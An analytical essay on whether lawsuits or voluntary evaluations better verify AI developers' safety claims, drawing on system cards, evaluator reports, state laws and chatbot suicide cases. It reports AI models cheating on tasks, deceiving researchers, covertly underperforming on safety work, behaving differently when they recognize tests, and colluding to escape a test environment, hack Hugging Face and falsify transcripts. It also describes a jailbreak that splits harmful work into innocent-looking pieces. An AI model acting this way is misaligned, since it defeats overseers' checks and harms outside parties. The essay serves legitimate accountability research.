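# Could courts verify AI safety claims better than voluntary evaluation?

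## Safety claims and two ways of checking them

Companies that build large AI models make public claims about how safe the models are, mostly in system cards, the documents they publish with each model to report its safety tests and results. Under voluntary evaluation, the developer usually runs most of the tests itself and lets chosen outsiders run others on terms it has agreed to. A lawsuit is another way to check the same claims. In this adversarial legal process, opposing parties gather evidence and challenge each other's, and a judge or jury decides between them. It is unclear whether that would test safety claims better than voluntary evaluation does, mainly because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model.

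Someone who believes that a chatbot harmed them can type questions into the public product and keep the answers, but can gather little other evidence alone. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over AI and older automated systems. It lists seven things that developers have and challengers mostly lack: the model, its data, internal documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. The challenger has to justify a request for access, and often cannot do so without the information that access would provide. Outside evaluators face a milder version of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, notes that most outside assessments use only public information and public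 products. A developer that shares more can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

A court can order a company to hand over material, and that material sometimes changes the assessment of a claim. Cen and colleagues describe FST, a program for interpreting DNA evidence. After a federal court ordered disclosure of its source code in 2016, an audit found that the program left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and the omission overstated the likelihood of guilt. Such orders are not routine. In 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that uses the same method, courts declined to compel disclosure 21 times. The leading cases were criminal prosecutions, so the ratio may not carry over to civil suits against AI developers.

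Judges have begun to make demands of those developers. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes an order that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, preserve all user logs, including ones users had deleted. Commentators disagree about whether the judge overstepped or simply acted where lawmakers had not.

### Five kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement about what its AI system will or will not do, how well its safeguards work, or which safety steps the developer took. There are five kinds of safety claim, and the evidence that could refute a claim depends largely on its kind.

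Some safety claims concern capability, meaning what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains a typical example. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but, "with some uncertainty", that it cannot replace the rare experts whom a new weapon would require. One convincing demonstration that it can replace them would refute the second judgment, but a failed attempt would do much less to confirm it, since the testers may not have tried hard enough. Developers also publish capability claims that sound like warnings. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2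 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Claims about behavior describe what a model tends to do, usually as a rate. On the launch page for an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and its predecessor, running without the safeguards used in the public product, did so in 48%. These rates apply to the tasks tested, and harder or longer tasks may produce different ones.

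Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and refusal training meant to keep a capable model from causing harm, and a jailbreak is a technique for getting past them. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How much this claim covers depends on its wording. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, a claim that someone could also test.

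Other claims are about which safety steps a company took. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", a check that can stop employees from using a model until it passes. Such claims concern past events inside a company, so emails, test records and the people involved can confirm or contradict them. Courts deal with such questions all the time. A single sentence can also combine a claim about steps with a claim about behavior. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts (a step) and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% (behavior).

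Predictions of future risk are the hardest safety claims to check. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its model as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. No current test could confirm that rating, but an investigator could still ask what the company knew when it chose the rating and whether its staff believed it.

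### How a civil case proceeds

A civil case in a US federal court starts when a plaintiff files a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses it to describe the injury, say how the defendant caused it, show that the court has power to hear the case and ask for a remedy. The remedy may be money, an order to do or stop doing something (an injunction), or a declaration of the parties' rights. State courts have their own rules but follow broadly the same stages.

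The defendant can answer the complaint or first file a motion to dismiss it. According to U.S. Courts, the usual grounds are that the court lacks jurisdiction, that the plaintiff did not deliver the complaint properly, that the law does not recognize the legal claim, or that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a personal connection to the harm. To decide whether the law recognizes the claim, the judge generally takes the alleged facts as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the case ends at this stage, the court has not tested the safety claim.

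If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Some of this questioning can take place in depositions, where lawyers question a witness before trial and a court reporter records every word. No judge sits in on a deposition, and journalists have no right to attend. Material exchanged in discovery becomes part of the trial record only if someone introduces it as evidence.

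Two kinds of motion then often determine whether a case goes to trial. In a motion for summary judgment, one side argues that no factual dispute needs a trial and that the law clearly favors it. In an expert motion, one side asks the judge to exclude the other side's expert witnesses. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, require the judge to screen expert testimony for reliability. Expert motions matter a great deal in AI cases because a plaintiff can hardly prove how a model behaves, or why, without an expert.

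At trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law. The jury of six to twelve people decides whether the defendant is responsible for the harm and how much it must pay. Its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. If both sides give up their right to a jury, the judge decides everything (a bench trial). The losing side can appeal to a higher court, which works from the written record, looks mainly for legal error and does not hear the witnesses again.

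The plaintiff has to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. That standard applies to the plaintiff's legal claim and has no fixed relation to any percentage in a system card. A jury could find that a chatbot probably contributed to one person's death even if the developer's figure for safe responses across all users is correct. A verdict for the developer would not establish that its model is safe, because the plaintiff may have failed to prove some other element, such as causation. According to U.S. Courts, the "overwhelming majority" of cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement.

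### Six tests for comparing the methods

A checker can only assess what it can see. According to Brundage and colleagues, a serious audit may need the model's inner workings, training details, governance records and staff interviews. The developer decides how much of this to show in a voluntary evaluation, whereas in a lawsuit a judge can decide, usually after the parties have argued about relevance and cost.

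The next test is independence, which depends on who chooses and pays the checker and what the checker could lose by reporting bad news. In the DNA litigation, a New Jersey appeals court considered seven peer-reviewed studies that supported TrueAllele and, as Cen and colleagues recount, noted that the program's developer had written six of them. The court granted the defense access to the source code. Lawsuits do not remove bias, because each side ordinarily pays its own experts, but they give each side a motive to expose bias in the other's evidence.

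At first sight, professional evaluators seem better equipped than courts to judge technical claims. They study AI models for a living, whereas jurors and most judges must rely on experts. Cen and colleagues add that independent experts are becoming scarce as AI companies hire more of them, a shortage that affects both methods.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust models and the software around them, so speed matters. Voluntary evaluators can work at roughly that pace. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of biological risks that took 18 days, from receiving access on October 26 to delivering the final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. In federal court, a defendant generally has 21 days just to answer the complaint.

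Publicity means that findings reach outsiders in enough detail for them to examine. Neither method achieves this reliably. Contracts between developers and evaluators rarely become public. Most court filings do, but U.S. Courts notes that the evidence and terms of a settlement often stay out of public view. Publicity also trades off against access, because a company will usually show more to someone who has promised confidentiality.

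The last difference is what happens when a claim turns out to be wrong. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. This was a good and quick result, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to act. A court can impose damages or an injunction on a company that is unwilling to act, though it may do so years after the model has left the market.

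### A fictional claim

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its chatbot responds safely in over 99% of conversations with users in crisis. It cites a test of 1,000 short conversations in which the chatbot failed 3 times. An outsider later tests the same chatbot in 200 long conversations and finds 12 failures. The failure rate is 0.3% in the developer's test and 6% in the outsider's, and both counts may be accurate.

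Real tests have also found a gap between short and long conversations. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, without the standing instructions that its consumer chatbot receives, 99.30% of the responses were harmless. In simulated conversations of several turns, the model responded appropriately throughout in only 60%, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the consumer chatbot's instructions, the figure was 94%. The two kinds of test use different grading criteria, so the drop from 99% to 60% does not isolate the effect of length. Anthropic published all of these figures, whereas the fictional developer published none for long conversations. One real counterpart to the outsider is Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems. In August 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between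 users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Three developers gave it privileged access for part of the work.

The word "safely" is also open to dispute. In suicide-related conversations, users' intentions are often ambiguous, and Anthropic says the appropriate response "is not always clear-cut". The fictional developer could argue that some of the outsider's 12 failures were acceptable answers. The outsider could reply that people in crisis tend to talk for a long time, so the developer should have tested long conversations. The developer may have done so before publishing and seen the failures, but only its own records and staff could show whether it did.

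## What voluntary evaluation establishes

The largest AI developers now follow roughly the same routine before a release. They test the model internally, give a few outside evaluators access, publish a system card, and usually review what the evaluators plan to publish. State laws have started to require parts of this routine, but the developer still mostly decides which tests count, who gets access to the model, and for how long.

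### Internal tests and the system card

OpenAI runs its internal tests under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines High and Critical capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI set the thresholds and judged the results itself, and readers of the card cannot tell whether any unreported tests had worse results.

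Some safety claims also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it argued that the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the earlier rating, and Anthropic has since given the next version of Fable a higher risk rating.

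Developers can also revise a system card after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and changed the alignment section six days later. The new text clarifies which tests the company built after training the model. It also expands the launch version's discussion of the work's limits, including the caveat that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

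### The terms for outside evaluators

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts let evaluators use their findings in research, provided the text is "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". They treat the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluators' own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the result. By default it provides the models meant for the public, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it.

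One of the excerpts lets recipients disclose confidential information that a law or court order requires them to disclose, after they try to limit the disclosure or obtain a protective order.

One example of these terms in practice is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June 2026. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and what risks that creates. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning) and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions after their review. But it told readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information,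 and that the evaluation should not count as robust formal oversight.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time, but considered none of its estimates robust. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left those attempts out (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). Relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR concluded that the model was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI makes the stronger claim in its system card that the model is below High, which METR's conclusion does not confirm.

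Publication review seems to have changed little of what METR wrote. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. METR's need for future access may influence its reports more. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None had a right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact their own non-public information. Any participant could also withdraw without the public learning of it, so readers cannot know whether another company did. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible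 nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. The report still concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Evaluators can avoid such pressures by testing models without the developer's help, but they seldom do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose model weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and computing credits.

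Governments also test models before release. OpenAI works with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Few private evaluators have comparable leverage. But the public learns less about the terms of government testing. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

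### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also finds the access much more restrictive than promised.

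The most detailed public terms for a voluntary evaluation are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, selected internal alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of its report and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

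The right to talk about refusals has already proved useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. By December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps enough to prevent a definitive finding. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, outsiders might have seen only an inconclusive report.

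### What companies have disclosed against their interest

Despite these limits, voluntary evaluation has produced some damaging information. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. So internal tests can stop a commercially important release. But outsiders have trouble learning from such a case, because developers publish system cards with the models they release, and a model that fails its tests may never get one.

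OpenAI has also published accounts of its AI agents misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counted 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident quiet, but it voluntarily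 brought in outside investigators.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, once to provide more transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

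OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and dates. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The last omission was serious because, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, of which OpenAI let it publish thirty. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and METR had not seen it in advance or checked its claims. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed after both reports came out.

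METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future, and says this worry affected its drafting but not its substantive conclusions. Evaluators still sometimes publish unwelcome results. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. In three-week exercises at Anthropic and at OpenAI, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor each company's internal agents.

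These cases show that voluntary evaluation can uncover unfavorable results. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such results there were, so the cases can't show how many were withheld. Companies may also never run some tests, partly because a record of a known danger could be used in a lawsuit. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, judged that more developers were testing for serious risks but that the tests' validity was weak and external reviews were "far from independent". The embedded pilots are partly a response to that criticism, but they have not yet produced results.

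### Models that recognize tests

Even a fully independent evaluator with good access can get misleading results, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Evaluators would measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but would not move it toward 5%.

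Good evidence suggests that current models can, to some degree, recognize when they are being tested. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. Evaluators can look for this reasoning if the developer gives them the raw chain of thought, but they cannot count on finding it because a model might recognize a test without writing that down.

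Good results are hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehavior. If a later model misbehaves less, it may be safer or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks that a conventional test before release cannot tell which is true, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

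The records of a test can be unreliable as well. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check the transcripts for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. A court that ordered OpenAI to hand over its logs would receive the falsified passages too, and would need an expert to find them.

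### Late notice and a dispute over dismissals

Voluntary disclosure can also come too late for the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, so it could not assess its own exposure for about three months. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

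Evaluators depend on employees speaking to them frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether employees can. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR.

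The other two gave different accounts. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

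OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link that pattern to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In Korbak's case, the two accounts could both be partly true, since a company might consider it mishandling information when an employee believes he is answering an evaluator's questions. An outsider would need to know what Korbak shared and what the rules allowed to settle this, and neither is public.

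The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on October 22 and joined the embedded pilots in November. The effect on employees is harder to observe, but the three say that colleagues have become afraid to speak up. If they are right, future evaluators may get more guarded answers.

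### What state law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

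Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow and includes, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It probably excludes an intrusion with minor effects, such as the one in Australia. The law also does not require a developer to notify a foreign government.

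SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For the largest developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a chatbot responds safely to 99% of users in crisis would therefore not normally violate this rule, even if many people relied on it.

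Large developers that break these rules face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

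New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that the attorney general would be able to sue developers that make false statements or fail to report. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

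Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties but goes further on verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. From then on, these developers will not be able to refuse outside scrutiny altogether.

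An attorney general can use the California and New York laws to punish a false safety claim. Someone harmed by an AI system cannot collect those penalties and must sue on another legal basis. An evaluator's report may help that person's lawyers decide what to look for, though a court might exclude the report as hearsay.

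## Turning a safety claim into a lawsuit

A developer does not break the law merely by publishing a wrong figure in a system card. To have a court examine the figure, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, meaning a recognized legal wrong, and has to prove each of its elements. The court decides only whether the plaintiff has proved them. In doing so, it may learn a great deal about the model's safety or almost nothing, depending on the wrong alleged.

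### Matching legal claims to safety claims

Six kinds of legal claim could reach the safety claims that developers make. Details vary between states.

| Legal claim | Safety claims it can test | What the plaintiff must prove | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Behavior, safeguards | The design was unsafe and caused an injury | The injured person, or the family or estate after a death |
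| Failure to warn | Capability, behavior | The developer gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or could have known about, and this caused an injury | The same people |
| Negligence | Safety steps | The developer had a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury | The same people |
| Consumer deception | Specific claims made to the public | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and cost the plaintiff money | Customers who lost money |
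| Securities fraud | Any claim important to investors, including predictions | The company misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and they relied on the claim and lost money | Investors who bought or sold; federal regulators, who need not prove reliance or loss |
| State enforcement | Claims made to the public | The company used a deceptive or unfair practice; usually no individual injury | The state's attorney general |

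A design-defect suit comes closest to testing how a model behaves. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. An AI developer would then have to defend its own safety evidence before a jury.

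Design-defect liability is often strict, which means that taking care, such as by testing thoroughly, is no defense. In a negligence case, a developer that released a dangerous model could still win if it had taken reasonable care, so negligence law fits claims about the safety steps a developer took.

Some plaintiffs also use broader theories of negligence. Lawyers asked a California court to coordinate eight suits over ChatGPT, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of them rely on "negligence per se". Under this theory, breaking a law meant to protect people, such as the ban on encouraging suicide, counts as a failure of care. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, adds a count of "negligent undertaking". Under that theory, a company that takes on a protective task, such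 as detecting users in crisis, must do it carefully even if it had no duty to take it on.

Deception and securities claims are about statements, so they can be based directly on what a system card says. Courts usually treat vague praise as sales talk, while a specific figure is easier to prove false. A developer could argue that consumers don't read system cards and so can't have relied on them. Investors may well read them, but courts allow some leeway for sincere opinions. A rating such as Anthropic's "low rather than very low" would normally mislead investors only if the company did not believe it or left out facts that undercut it.

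### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In October, their law firm, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which has seven counts.

The first two counts allege strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. The third and fourth allege the same two faults as negligence. The fifth alleges that the OpenAI companies, but not Altman, violated California's Unfair Competition Law. The sixth is a wrongful death claim, in which the parents sue for their own loss. The seventh is a survival action, which covers the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The parents bring every count except the sixth as Adam's legal successors.

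According to the Raines, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Their evidence for this is second-hand so far. The one-week figure comes from unnamed "reports", and the quote "We basically failed at the process" comes from an unnamed employee. Discovery could replace such accounts with test plans, emails and sworn testimony.

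The Raines also use OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5 against the company. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100% in the "self-harm/instructions" category when testers gave it single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer from this that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. The figures give the family a concrete reason to ask for the original test records, though they don't prove the inference.

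A rushed test is not a legal wrong in itself. It matters little to the strict-liability design count, where the jury judges the product, but more to negligence and to punitive damages, for which the Raines allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. They also have to show that the short schedule caused the death. Even a careless schedule did not cause it if three more months of testing would not have revealed how GPT-4o behaves in long conversations with a suicidal teenager.

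The design counts depend more on a change in OpenAI's rules. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to provide crisis resources and encourage users to seek support, but not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that the old rule proves a safer design was available. They add that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that no safeguard ended a conversation.

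In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, blamed misuse of the product, and pointed to terms of use that bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that the chatbot had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines say that it often gave no warning. With so many messages, both claims could be true, and a jury could check them against the full transcripts. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the chatbot a "software based service" in its filings in the ChatGPT cases. If the courts accept that description, the strict-liability counts could fail, because product liability has traditionally covered goods and not services.

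More than a year after the Raines sued, no jury has heard their case. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined it with 11 others in February 2026, with OpenAI's support and over the Raines' objection. The order also paused all twelve cases, barring discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the coordinated cases had grown to 33, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. Coordination has delayed the Raines' case, but it lets the families share the work of reviewing what their lawyers expect to be terabytes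 of data.

### The ruling in Garcia

Another court has already considered whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also named the company's founders and Google as defendants. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and a violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices among her claims.

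In May 2025 the federal judge rejected the defendants' argument that Character.AI was a service, because Garcia had alleged harm from defects in the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The ruling treats the app as a product only where the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

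That line is easy to draw for a missing age check but much harder to draw for the model itself, because a language model's design shows mainly in the sentences it produces. A claim that a chatbot responds safely in 99% of conversations is a claim about those sentences. A developer could argue that the sentences are expression, and a plaintiff could answer that a predictable rate of dangerous replies is a defect like any other.

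Garcia did not have to prove her allegations, because the ruling came on a motion to dismiss. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, and no court decided whether the app was safe. Other courts may follow the ruling but do not have to.

### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida's attorney general investigated OpenAI before suing it in June 2026. An attorney general can usually demand documents and testimony before filing a complaint, which gives states an advantage over private plaintiffs, such as families, who normally have to sue first.

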